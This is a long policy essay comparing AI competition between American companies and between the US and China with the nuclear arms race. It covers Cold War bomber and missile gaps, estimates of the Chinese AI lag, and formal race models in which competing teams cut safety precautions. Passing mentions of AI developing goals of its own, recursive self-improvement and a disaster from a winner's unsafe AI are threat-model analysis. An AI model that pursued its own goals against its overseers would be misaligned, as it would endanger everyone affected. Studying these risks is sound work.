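Unlike spending on missiles, investment in AI also has to earn a profit. Ferguson cites a calculation that $9 trillion of investment would need a 10 percent return, or $900 billion in profit a year, which would take about $2.7 trillion in annual revenue. He calls that ambitious. If customers don't pay, investors will stop lending, whatever China is doing. A government, by contrast, can keep buying missiles for as long as it is afraid.

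### The objection that AI is not an arm

Lewis argues that competition in AI is not an arms race, because an arms race means building arms and AI is a software tool that is "not easily made lethal". Other critics make the same point by calling AI a *general-purpose technology*, meaning one that, like electricity, has uses across the whole economy.

A country that already has a second-strike capability gains little from another thousand warheads. Companies have no similar point at which better AI stops being useful, since it writes software and helps to design drugs, so American developers would keep improving their models even if every Chinese rival closed. American patients may also benefit if Chinese researchers use AI to find a cancer treatment, whereas a new Chinese missile only endangers Americans. The people who decide what AI to build are mostly executives with customers and shareholders,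 while the Manhattan Project worked only for the US government.

General-purpose technologies also take time to have an effect. The *Modern War Institute* essay draws on the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who has argued that electricity and the internet took years or decades to spread, and that a country's ability to use such a technology often matters more than inventing it. The atomic bomb, by contrast, changed world politics within days, and everyone could see why. Even the arrival of superintelligence might not be obvious. American weather aircraft detected the first Soviet atomic test by catching radioactive particles in paper filters, but a program becoming more intelligent than its makers would leave no such physical trace.

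These are good reasons not to call the whole competition an arms race. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, a review of the field, Hatz (2025) finds that scholars tend to reject the label for AI competition in general and prefer terms such as "technology race". But she also finds that they agree such a race could contain an arms race in military applications of AI.

Armed forces want autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without human intervention once switched on, and software that plans operations faster than an enemy can. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) treats these military uses separately from the risks of civilian AI, as diplomats increasingly do. In January 2026 the American secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, announced a strategy to create an "AI-first warfighting force across all domains".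 If another country builds up its own military AI in response, the two will be in an arms race in the ordinary sense of the term.

But the inner race has no clear boundary. Ferguson describes a proposal, which he attributes to Shyam Sankar of Palantir, to give the military new commercial models within 30 days of their public release. A model that helps students with their homework in June could then be helping officers plan an attack in July. A Chinese planner who studies satellite pictures of an American data center can't tell whether it is for commercial or military work, and its owner may not have decided. This creates a *security dilemma*, in which one state's steps to benefit itself make another less safe and leave both worse off. Commercial growth can therefore set off military reactions even when nobody intends it to. Lewis is right that most AI is not a weapon, but a cautious rival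 has to plan for the part that could become one.

Nuclear technology had civilian uses too. Ferguson observes that engineers built a bomb little more than five years after the discovery of how fission works, but did not open a nuclear power station until 1951. By his count, the world now has about 12,300 warheads and 436 working reactors. The two totals are hard to compare, since one reactor can power a city and most warheads will, with luck, never be used. Still, his example shows that peaceful uses need not come first or grow fastest. With the present kind of AI they did come first, because companies put chatbots on the market before armies had worked out how to use them.

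### What 43 studies do with the comparison

Why do so many people study one race to learn about the other if the two differ this much? Hatz searched two large indexes of scholarly work, a preprint collection and the web for academic articles, preprints and policy reports in English. She kept works that were mainly about AI risks or governance and that explicitly drew lessons from nuclear history, strategy or institutions. After adding some from the reference lists, she had 43.

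Papers that compare AI with nuclear technology fall into four groups. The first covers how people handled nuclear technology in its early years, including the physicist Leo Szilard's attempts to keep fission research secret. The second covers rivalry between states and borrows ideas such as deterrence. The third covers international bodies and agreements, and much of it is about whether AI needs an equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency. The fourth covers safety rules within a country, and mostly compares AI with nuclear power stations rather than with an arms race. Writers in this group want AI developers to show that risks are below a fixed threshold before going ahead, to report accidents and near-misses, and to be liable for disasters.

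The papers justify the comparison with some broad similarities. Both technologies came out of scientific breakthroughs, have peaceful and military uses, matter to the balance of power, and might do harm on a global scale. The papers also agree on the main differences. AI is software, which is harder to monitor than uranium. It is developing faster than nuclear technology did, and private companies dominate it, whereas governments controlled nuclear work from early on. Experts also still disagree about how dangerous AI is, while the bomb's destructive power was clear after Hiroshima.

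Hatz argues that the comparison can still be useful, because most authors do not want to copy nuclear policy. Some borrow concepts, and she describes a model by Stafford and colleagues that combines the security dilemma of a nuclear arms race with the economics of a patent race, where nobody knows how close the finish is and the first to reach it takes most of the reward. Others look for warnings. The philosopher Toby Ord studied how Soviet spies got secrets out of the Manhattan Project and concluded that AI developers should not put off safety work in the hope that secrecy will give them time at the end. Still others use history to make bold proposals respectable. Serious people proposed in the 1940s that states hand dangerous nuclear work over to an international body, which makes it harder to dismiss a similar idea for AI as naive.

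This is a good defence of studying nuclear history, but it proves less than it may seem to. Hatz counts differences between the two fields as a benefit, and rightly says that learning a nuclear policy would fail for AI is itself a lesson. But if similarities and differences both count in favour of the comparison, no finding could count against it. A warning from nuclear history also applies to AI only if the two fields share some mechanism. Ord's lesson, for example, holds only if ideas leak out of AI companies roughly as they leaked out of Los Alamos. Hatz concedes that some minimal similarity is necessary, but each author still has to show that it exists in the case they discuss.

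Her selection of works also favors the comparison. She left out works that discussed the analogy without examining a nuclear case closely, and works that made no recommendations. A short article arguing that the whole comparison is a mistake would probably not have qualified, although she does answer several critics who hold that view. She also excluded proposals to extend existing treaties and laws to particular uses of AI, such as AI-enabled weapons, which the term "arms race" fits best.

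### Ferguson's case for the comparison

Ferguson (2026) makes the boldest recent claim that competition in AI resembles the nuclear arms race in *AI Is the Most Dangerous Arms Race in History*, his shorter version for The Free Press. He sees two barely controlled races, one between about five American companies and the other between the United States and China. His argument requires only that one side has a capability the other has good reason to fear, whether or not AI is a weapon in Lewis's sense.

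In the longer paper, Ferguson's main evidence is Mythos, a model Anthropic announced in spring 2026 that is exceptionally good at finding flaws in software. In OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, it found a 27-year-old flaw that would have let an attacker crash any computer running the system. A defender has to find and repair every such flaw, because an attacker needs only one. Anthropic expected others to match the model within six to 18 months, so the United States would have this capability at least six months before China. Ferguson likens this to the American atomic monopoly of 1945 to 1949. He thinks Xi Jinping, who has less reason than Stalin had to count on American restraint, might decide to act first.

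Ferguson's history can support a calmer view. The Soviet Union faced a real American monopoly for four years and spent them building its own bomb rather than attacking. The American lead in software attacks may last a fraction of that time, and Ferguson himself says that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 may already have matched Mythos, so this was hardly a monopoly even within the United States. Unlike a bomb, the capability can also make potential targets harder to attack. Anthropic gave more than 50 large organisations access to Mythos so that they could fix flaws in their systems, which attackers could then no longer exploit.

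Ferguson's claims about Xi are mostly inference. He cites an article in which China's head of state security calls for research into the risks of new technologies, but this falls short of a plan to strike first, and analysts disagree about whether China is racing at all. Ferguson is more convincing about the general danger that, when both sides expect a gap to close soon, the leader may be tempted to use its advantage and the follower may panic.

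He prefers to compare the companies with the New York mafia of the 1950s. Five firms, like the five families in *The Godfather*, are fighting over a huge new market, and no regulator is strong enough to stop them. The comparison is entertaining but unfair, because the companies can settle their disputes in court. Still, it illustrates that the firms would need a binding agreement with each other as well as one between governments, because any company that slowed down alone would lose business to the rest. The nuclear arms race has no good parallel for this, since Boeing and Lockheed competed for missile contracts but could not decide to sell missiles to the public.

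### Gibbons on the Manhattan Project

That difference is close to the centre of *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026), a commentary in the defence publication War on the Rocks. Gibbons writes that analysts have compared AI to electricity, the Industrial Revolution, contact with extraterrestrials and at least fifty other things, and that the nuclear comparison appears to have prevailed. American officials use it freely, and in February 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Gibbons believes that such talk misdirects policy, and that analysts have neglected three parts of the comparison: who controls the decision to use the technology, how safety works in the two fields, and the Manhattan Project framing itself.

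She finds the comparison partly helpful on the question of control. An American president can order a nuclear launch without anyone else's consent, and most Americans tell pollsters they are uncomfortable with this. The head of a leading AI company can also make a decision that affects millions of people. But a launch order does its damage within the hour, through a chain of command, while the damage from releasing a model comes later, from strangers who use it to attack computer networks or design a biological weapon. Requiring a second official to approve a launch would deal with most of the nuclear problem, but requiring a second person to approve a model release would help less, because thousands of other people then decide how to use the model.

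Gibbons wants the US government to have space and time to deal with these threats. Thinking of AI as a second Manhattan Project works against that, because someone who does so will naturally ask how to finish faster and may not ask who will be using the result a month later. The wartime project gave the public nothing to use and had an obvious finishing point, the test in New Mexico, whereas today's AI companies release products every few weeks and have no agreed finishing point.

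It is less certain how much the comparison to the Manhattan Project drives policy. The Genesis Mission was announced with that comparison, but it is mainly a computing platform for scientists. Officials may invoke the Manhattan Project to get money and then spend it on something different.

### Nuclear winter and other comparisons

In 2023 hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In *Today's AI Threat*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in February 2024, Daniel Zimmer and Johanna Rodehau-Noack object that this encourages people to picture a sudden, total catastrophe. They warn that the same all-or-nothing thinking drove some of the most dangerous behaviour of the nuclear arms race, and suggest comparing AI to nuclear winter instead.

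Nuclear winter is the theory that smoke from burning cities would block sunlight and ruin harvests, including in countries far from the fighting. Scientists worked it out only in the 1980s, when the superpowers had already had nuclear weapons for more than thirty years. Its severity is still uncertain because it depends on weather, crops and trade all failing together. Zimmer and Rodehau-Noack similarly see AI as a disturbance that spreads through systems people rely on. Their examples are disinformation, political polarisation and fake images that make it harder to know what is true.

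Nuclear winter has one major advantage over the arms race as a comparison for AI. It would bring hunger even to a country that fired first and destroyed its enemy, so it makes little sense to ask who won. If the worst effects of AI also reach every country, a national lead offers little protection from them. But nuclear winter begins with a war that somebody decides to fight, whereas fake images can spread slowly without anyone deciding that they should. Sudden harm from AI has also become easier to take seriously since 2024. A model that can break into most of the world's servers could do its harm in an afternoon.

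Other comparisons highlight other features of AI. Electricity shows how slowly a technology can spread, and aviation shows how an industry can learn from its accidents. Climate change resembles AI in that many people contribute to the harm but none of them causes it alone. Lewis prefers to compare AI to the internet, and says that nobody talked about an "internet arms race" 25 years ago, even though the internet changed a great deal.

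The White House prefers to compare competition in AI to the space race. In a study that Hatz reviews, Barnhart uses that race to show how much countries will spend on prestige. The moon landing gave the United States no territory or weapons, but everyone knew who had got there first. If prestige is a large part of what Washington and Beijing want from AI, they may worry as much about a rival's announcements as about what its machines can do.

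## Why do rivals misjudge each other's progress?

Three times between 1939 and 1961, Americans hurried to build weapons because they believed an enemy was ahead or soon would be. Each time, the enemy was behind. American officials now make similar claims about Chinese AI, with better evidence on some points and worse on others.

### The German bomb

Chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission in December 1938. Germany also had excellent physicists and, after it seized part of Czechoslovakia, a supply of uranium. In August 1939 the refugee physicist Leo Szilard persuaded Albert Einstein to sign a letter warning President Roosevelt that a bomb might be possible. Fear that Germany would get one first later drew many scientists into the Manhattan Project. (Einstein himself never worked on it, because the Army would not clear him.)

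Germany had a nuclear project, but it stayed small. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’*, Hitler decided against an all-out effort in June 1942. His armaments minister, Albert Speer, and the physicists thought a bomb would take three to four years, too long to affect the war, and Germany needed the labour and materials for other weapons. That month, Roosevelt approved full-scale work on the American bomb.

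The Americans learned in late 1944 that the Germans did not even have a working reactor. An intelligence team following the Allied armies had found German scientists' papers in Strasbourg. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos because his reason for working on the bomb was gone. Nearly everyone else stayed, and the United States used the bomb on Japan.

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists essay defends the decision to start the Manhattan Project, given how little anyone knew in 1942. That defense is fair, because even a small chance of a Nazi bomb justified a large effort, and the scientists could not have known that the chance was close to zero. Better intelligence could have freed resources for the rest of the war effort, since the project took 0.4 percent of American GDP in 1944.

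### The bomber gap

In July 1955 the Soviet Union flew its new long-range bomber, which NATO called the Bison, at an air display near Moscow. By the usual account, ten of them flew past, turned out of sight and came back with eight more, so foreign observers counted 28. American analysts combined such sightings with guesses about how fast Soviet factories could build bombers, and some predicted that the Soviet Union would have about 800 heavy bombers by 1960.

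The Soviet Union never had more than about 200 long-range bombers in that period. Its Bison bomber could not comfortably reach the United States and return, and Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev preferred to spend on missiles. From July 1956, American U-2 spy planes photographed Soviet airfields and did not find the expected fleet. But the flights were secret, so President Eisenhower could not publish the pictures to calm his critics. Congress had already voted the Air Force roughly $900 million more than he wanted. Boeing had built 744 B-52 bombers when production ended in 1962.

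### The missile gap

The next alarm followed Sputnik. The CIA and other US intelligence agencies jointly forecast how many intercontinental missiles the Soviet Union might have, and those forecasts have since been declassified.

| Date of estimate | Soviet intercontinental missiles |
|---|---|
| December 1957 | Up to 10 prototypes ready between mid-1958 and mid-1959 |
| August 1958 | Possibly 100 in 1960 and 500 in 1961 or 1962 |
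| June 1961 | 50 to 100 launchers already in place |
| September 1961 | 10 to 25 launchers already in place |

Even the last estimate was probably too high. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists essay quotes Daniel Ellsberg, a former RAND analyst who advised on nuclear policy, recalling that the 1961 estimate was "exactly four" missiles, all at Plesetsk in northern Russia. His memory does not match the declassified range, but four is close to what historians now think the Soviet Union had ready. The missile that had launched Sputnik was enormous and took hours to fuel with liquid oxygen, so Khrushchev bought only a few and waited for a better design. Meanwhile, he boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages.

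Satellite photographs corrected the error. The U-2s had covered only part of the Soviet Union, and their flights stopped in May 1960 after Soviet forces shot one down. That August an American Corona satellite returned its first film, which showed more Soviet territory than all the U-2 flights together. A year later the analysts had seen most of the likely missile sites and found hardly any missiles.

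By then the United States had about 40 Atlas and Titan missiles on land, roughly 80 more on submarines, and hundreds of B-52s. John F. Kennedy had campaigned on the missile gap in 1960. He learned soon after taking office that the gap was doubtful, but still ordered a large force. By 1967 the country had 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

### How a guess becomes a gap

Secrecy made all three mistakes possible, but it does not explain why all three overstated the enemy's strength. Worst-case planning partly explains this. The missile forecasts of 1958 described what Soviet industry could produce if the government gave missiles the highest priority. Politicians and journalists then repeated the figures as predictions of what it would produce. Planners had some excuse for assuming the worst, since being caught unprepared for 500 missiles would have been much worse than buying too many of their own.

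Competition for money also influenced estimates of Soviet strength. The Air Force, which wanted bombers and missiles, tended to give the highest estimates. The Army and Navy, competing for the same budget, thought the Soviet force was much smaller, and officials sidelined their dissent. The Army and Navy were right, though their low estimates also served their own interests. Khrushchev gained too if Americans believed in missiles he didn't have, and his boasts helped the Air Force make its case.

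Analysts who expect deception can also explain away missing evidence. When photographs showed no missile sites, some in the Air Force suspected that the Soviets had hidden them in barns, medieval towers and a war memorial. Lem's Pentagon similarly treats Soviet silence as proof of a secret computer.

Rivals sometimes underestimate each other's progress rather than exaggerate it. In July 1949 the CIA estimated that the Soviet Union would most likely have an atomic bomb by mid-1953, and by mid-1950 at the earliest. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

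### How far behind are Chinese models?

The most useful recent figure comes from the 80,000 Hours podcast episode *China's AI runs on American chips*. Across dozens of tests, the best Chinese models score about as well as American models did six and a half months earlier. David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, puts the gap at six to nine months.

A lag in months is easy to misread because its importance depends on how fast the leader is improving. Suppose the length of task that the best models can handle doubles every seven months. A lag of six and a half months then means that the leader can handle tasks less than twice as long. If the doubling takes four months, the same lag means tasks about three times as long. The difference in ability can therefore grow while the lag stays the same.

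Measures also differ because they compare different things. Most leading Chinese developers release *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run, while the best American models are mostly closed. Comparing open with closed models is therefore a rough substitute for comparing China with the United States. But a good open American model would narrow the gap without any Chinese progress, and a closed Chinese model would not narrow it, however good it was. An average over many subjects may also hide a weakness in one that matters, such as breaking into computer networks. A Chinese model that matches Anthropic's Mythos on mathematics and general knowledge may still be worse at finding flaws in software.

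Other figures compare resources. 80,000 Hours estimates that the United States has roughly 16 times China's computing power, and that China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth of the revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. These figures make the lead look much larger than six months, but they are a better guide to what each side can do next than to what its best model can do today.

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that rivalled the best American ones. It said the model had cost just $6 million to train, a figure that left out earlier research and experiments. Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day, and the investor Marc Andreessen called it AI's Sputnik moment. The comparison fits because in both cases people drew broader conclusions from a real achievement. Americans inferred from Sputnik a Soviet missile force that did not exist, and many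 people inferred from DeepSeek's model that China had caught up.

Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that the American fear of losing to China has outlasted the evidence for it. Evaluations over the past year have consistently put Chinese models behind, but people in Washington keep describing China as catching up or about to win. Qian thinks they mistake ambitions for achievements, resources for useful abilities, and single examples for the whole industry. Analysts in the 1950s made a similar mistake when they counted the bombers a factory could build as bombers that already existed.

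### Why AI is harder to count than missiles

Satellites can photograph missile launch sites, but Rendall and colleagues write that AI "escapes easy counting", and that assessments of its abilities are imprecise and often wrong. A photograph of a data center shows roughly how much power it can use, but not what the company is training or how well the training is going.

Tests of the models have their own problems. The questions may have been in the training data, so a model can repeat answers it couldn't work out. The same model may also do much better with more computing time or better tools. Developers test and use their newest systems internally before release, so outsiders are always comparing somewhat old models.

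Copying also makes progress harder to judge. In *distillation*, a developer trains one model on another's outputs. Arbel and Tokson (2026) report in the Lawfare article *The AI Race Isn't Real* that Anthropic documented more than 16 million exchanges conducted for this purpose by three Chinese companies through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. China's government calls the accusations unfounded, according to *Five ways the US and China clash over AI* (The Straits Times, 2026). If they are true, a Chinese model's score partly reflects American work, and it is hard to predict how well its maker would do without access to American models.

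Bluffing is also easier in AI than it was in the nuclear arms race, when Khrushchev had to fly real bombers. The AI researcher Missy Cummings, cited in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists essay, warns that a country could fake an advance and lead its rivals to pursue something impossible. Underestimating a rival may be just as dangerous. Rendall and colleagues point out that a country could enter a crisis without knowing that an enemy had already broken into its networks, and that both sides might then expect to win.

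Americans can judge Chinese AI more directly than they could judge Soviet missiles in 1960, because they can download and test the best open Chinese models. Chinese analysts can see less of American AI, because OpenAI and Anthropic restrict access in China and keep their models closed. Beijing may therefore be more likely than Washington to misjudge its rival's progress, although most discussion of the gap concerns American fear of Chinese progress.

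### Is China racing to superintelligence?

Even a perfect measure of the gap would not show what China's government wants. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, concludes that the story of China racing to superintelligence for lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in Rendall and colleagues). In a longer passage, reprinted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), he argues that a race needs at least two competitors who are trying to win, and that the real race to AGI is mostly among American companies.

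He and Kristy Loke described the Chinese evidence in an essay for The Wire China. In 2025 most of the government's influential advisers doubted that AGI was near or that current methods could reach it. China's leaders had not made AGI a national goal, and there was no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project. They wanted businesses to adopt AI so that the economy could depend less on cheap exports.

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* adds more recent details, but it is not independent support because its author is one of Ó hÉigeartaigh's co-authors. China's main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. In the five-year plan of March 2026, officials promise only to "explore development paths" for general AI. The state also has not gathered the country's scarce computing power in one place, which a government project to build AGI would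 probably require. Jim VandeHei of Axios separately reached a similar view in *Inside China's mind on AI* (2026), which describes Chinese officials as intent on widespread domestic use of AI that they can monitor and steer.

The spending figures in Transformer are less convincing. It compares the roughly $2 billion that the Chinese start-up Zhipu has raised with the $13 billion that Microsoft alone put into OpenAI, but Zhipu is small by Chinese standards. Alibaba announced in 2025 that it would spend 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, on AI and cloud computing over three years. That is well below what its American rivals spend, but it is not trivial.

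There is good evidence that some Americans have used the AI race to advance their own interests. According to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites, Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in government funding. One official later decided that the claim was a sales pitch. Opponents of a California bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models warned that it would help China take the lead. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that the free world's survival was at stake, and then started a hedge fund that invests in chips, energy and data centers.

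These interests are a reason for suspicion, much as the Air Force's budget was, but they don't show that the claim is false. They also conflict, since Nvidia, which wants to sell chips to China, calls export controls misguided. And the American fear had some basis. It grew after China's State Council announced in 2017 that the country should become a world leader in AI by 2030.

Chip policy is ambiguous too. Rendall and colleagues note that the United States has allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which is odd for a country that thinks it is in a race for survival. US prosecutors have pursued several cases of suspected chip smuggling to China. After Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model nearly matched American rivals, a White House official accused the Chinese company of getting Nvidia chips illegally and using them remotely through Thailand. China's government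 disputes this. Even if the accusations are correct, a company that wants to sell a better chatbot needs these chips as much as one that wants to build superintelligence.

Chinese developers' own statements are the stronger evidence against Ó hÉigeartaigh. In September 2025 Eddie Wu, the head of Alibaba, called superintelligence the ultimate goal and AGI only the beginning. The following month, NBC News reported that China was starting to talk about superintelligence. The talk has since become more specific. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, "a very plain idea". jacquesthibs thinks Chinese companies now expect AGI but are not yet convinced about superintelligence.

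In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, warned that AI in an "intelligence explosion" could develop goals of its own and threaten human survival. The article did not call for slowing AI development, and some readers take it as the journal's view rather than a change of policy. Still, it is now harder to claim that China's leaders regard this danger as science fiction.

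On Brookings' podcast *The Beijing Brief* (2026), a speaker named Edelman said that both sides use the language of racing for their own purposes, Americans more so, but that in China the idea is "more baked into the dynamic". If he is right, searching Chinese policy documents for the term "AGI" will miss some of the rivalry.

Ó hÉigeartaigh is probably right to doubt that China has a state program to reach superintelligence first and dominate the world with it, since nobody has produced good evidence of one. China does want to be a leading power in AI, and some of its companies want to build AGI. These ambitions may be enough to worry American planners, because a Chinese company that built AGI for commercial reasons would still give its government access to it.

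### Can believing in a race start one?

Arbel and Tokson, two American law professors, reject the idea of a race for other reasons. Like Gibbons, they point out that AI has no finish line, and they add that ideas spread too quickly for a lead to last. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, and revealed little about how it worked. But competitors now knew that the approach could work, and four months later DeepSeek released its own reasoning model. When the leader speeds up, its followers may therefore speed up too.

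The lack of a finish line is a good objection to the White House's comparison with the moon landing, but a weaker one to the comparison with the nuclear arms race, which had no finish line either. Arbel and Tokson admit that their claim about leaks has exceptions. A few companies and countries have kept their lead in stealth aircraft and in the most advanced chip-printing machines for decades, because these depend on manufacturing skills that are hard to copy. Self-improving AI could be another exception if each improvement made the next one easier. Arbel and Tokson expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity to prevent this, but nobody has yet been able to test that.

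They are more persuasive about the effects of the belief itself. They call the race a "hyperstition", a belief that comes true because people act on it. The belief can set off a security dilemma, in which Washington takes Beijing's response to American spending as proof that the belief was right. *An AI race for strategic advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) had already distinguished the risks of the race story from those of an actual race.

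During the missile gap scare, the United States prepared for a large Soviet missile force that did not exist, and its build-up helped cause the Soviet Union to create one. The build-up left the Soviet Union far behind, and in 1962 Khrushchev put shorter-range missiles in Cuba, partly to make up for his lack of long-range ones. After he had to withdraw them, the Soviet Union built intercontinental missiles quickly, and by about 1970 it had more of them than the United States. Soviet leaders also had other reasons to want a larger force.

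With AI, each side already interprets the other's proposals as tactics. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development in September 2026, but he also urged democracies to keep their lead over autocracies as large as possible. China's Foreign Ministry complained of "narratives of threat". In *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development*, the researcher Leia Wang told CBS News that the Chinese government sees calls to slow down as an American attempt to assert dominance. That reading was not absurd, given what Amodei had written. Sacks told Fox News that China had already rejected a slowdown. "We don't have trust and we can't verify," he said, as the Associated Press reported in *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026).

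President Xi warned in June 2026 of a "loss of control" over AI, and Chinese state media regularly publish experts who reject the idea that anyone will win an AI race. *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026) collects several of their views for the Global Times. China would have reason to make such statements whether or not it was racing, so an American analyst can't learn much from them, and they aren't evidence of a secret program either.

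So far the belief has had more visible effects in the United States than in China. The Trump administration has used it to argue for fewer rules, while the Chinese government has not responded with a crash program that outsiders can detect. The belief's effect on China's safety debate is harder to see. According to Transformer, a Chinese participant at a 2025 meeting in Shanghai said that the American AI Action Plan, with its talk of global dominance, had made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety measures.

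The American companies would probably keep competing with each other even if everyone in Washington stopped worrying about China, but the amount of risk the government accepts because of China could change. Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States would have to be before it could safely slow down, and no one had a clear answer.

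## Why do competitors accept growing risks?

Better intelligence on Soviet missiles would have shown sooner that the missile gap was false, but it would not have ended the nuclear arms race. Two governments can keep building weapons even when each knows exactly what forces the other has and both want only to be safe.

The security dilemma, which the political scientist John Herz named in 1950, can lead competitors to accept growing risks. A country may buy missiles only to deter an attack, but its neighbour sees that they could also be used to start a war and buys some of its own. Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the dilemma is worst when attack is easier than defence and nobody can tell an attacker's weapons from a defender's. In software, the same tool can often be used for both attack and defence, as with Anthropic's Mythos.

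### Richardson's equations

The English physicist Lewis Fry Richardson had tried to forecast the weather by calculation, and he thought arms races might follow equations too. He was a Quaker and had served in an ambulance unit in the First World War. In his model, x and y are the military efforts of two countries, for example what they spend each year:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

Here dx/dt is how fast the first country's spending changes, and dy/dt is the same for the second country. The numbers k and l measure how strongly each country reacts to the other's arms, and a and b measure how strongly the cost of its own arms holds it back. The numbers g and h stand for grievances and ambitions that would make a country arm even if the other had no arms. Negative values of g and h represent goodwill.

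Spending stops changing when both speeds are zero, which means that ax = ky + g and by = lx + h. Spending will stay at these levels only if the countries' reactions to a small change die out. If the first country adds one unit of arms and keeps it, the other country's balancing level rises by l/b. The first country's own balancing level then rises by k/a times l/b, so one round of reactions turns one unit into kl/ab units. If ab > kl, this is less than one, so each round is smaller than the last and spending settles down. If ab < kl, each round is larger and spending runs away.

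A more formal derivation gives the same condition. The distance between actual spending and the balance point is a combination of two terms of the form e^(λt), where λ solves λ² + (a + b)λ + (ab − kl) = 0. Both solutions are real, with a negative sum, −(a + b), and a product of ab − kl. If the product is positive, both solutions are negative and the distance shrinks to zero. If the product is negative, one solution is positive and the distance grows without limit.

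Suppose two identical countries start with no arms, and spending is measured in billions of dollars a year. Cost restrains them strongly (a = b = 2), they react mildly to each other (k = l = 1), and each has a grievance of 10. The race is stable because ab, which is 4, is greater than kl, which is 1. Each country's annual spending reaches $6.3 billion after one year and $9.5 billion after three, and never exceeds $10 billion. If the values are swapped, so that a = b = 1 and k = l = 2, each country's annual spending reaches $17 billion after one year, $191 billion after three and about $1.5 trillion after five.

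The same instability can also lead to disarmament. If goodwill replaces the grievances in the runaway case (g = h = −10), the balance point is $10 billion. Two countries that start at $11 billion each will race, but if they start at $9 billion each they will disarm completely.

Richardson found that his equations fitted the budgets of the rival alliances before 1914 quite well, but he said they describe what people would do if they did not stop to think. The countries in the model never plan ahead, bluff, negotiate or change leaders. If both sides have grievances and start with almost no weapons, the model only lets their arsenals grow. Yet between 1965 and 1985 the American nuclear stockpile fell by a quarter while the Soviet one grew sixfold. The equations also leave out danger, so spending in the model can reach a trillion dollars without an accident or a war.

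### When the first to finish takes the prize

Richardson's equations describe a race with no end point, in which a country loses little by being slightly behind. That was roughly true of warheads once both superpowers could retaliate. In a patent race, however, an inventor who files one day late may get nothing. If the first country to reach superintelligence could dominate all others, saving a month might decide which country wins, so competitors would have a reason to skip careful testing that takes months.

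The Manhattan Project's scientists faced an early version of this choice. In 1942 Edward Teller suggested that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere, which would endanger everyone on earth. His colleagues calculated that it almost certainly could not, and the project went ahead with its test in July 1945, although Germany had surrendered in May.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race with this kind of shared danger. Each team has a capability c, its skill at building AI, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI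 succeeds, the payoff is 1 − e, where e is *enmity*. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capability, which is 0.8 for one and 0.6 for the other, and enmity is 0.5. If the stronger team chose a safety level of 0.6, the weaker one could win by going just below 0.4. Its payoff would be about 0.4, compared with 0.3 for letting its rival win (a 60 percent chance of a success worth half as much to it), so it would compete. The stronger team therefore has to lower its own safety to 0.4, where the weaker one no longer gains by competing. The stronger team then wins, with a 60 percent chance of disaster. In general, the winner's safety level is the gap in capability divided by enmity, here 0.2/0.5, up to a maximum of 1. If enmity were 1, the chance of disaster would be 80 percent, and if enmity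 were 0.2, the stronger team could win with complete safety.

The danger also depends on the number of teams and what they know. The table applies the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues to teams with enmity 1 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 2. One team's lead can therefore be up to twice what another could gain by dropping all its precautions.

| What each team knows | Chance of disaster, two teams | Chance of disaster, five teams |
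|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

The gap in capability between the best team and the next best usually shrinks as more teams compete, averaging 0.67 with two teams and 0.33 with five. Information about capability makes the race more dangerous, because a team that knows nothing about anyone's capability can't tell when cutting corners would change the result. If every team knows how capable the others are, two nearly level teams know they are close, and the leader gives up most of its precautions.

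Armstrong and colleagues write in their abstract that the danger increases as teams know more, but in their results it is safer for each team to know everyone's capability than only its own when enmity is low and cutting corners matters much more than skill. Extra teams can also reduce the danger if each knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal, because then only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is unlikely to beat many others.

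This result is a poor argument for keeping rivals ignorant of each other's strength, because teams in the model never overestimate a rival. In the 1950s, ignorance led the United States to believe in a "missile gap" and build weapons to counter Soviet missiles that did not exist.

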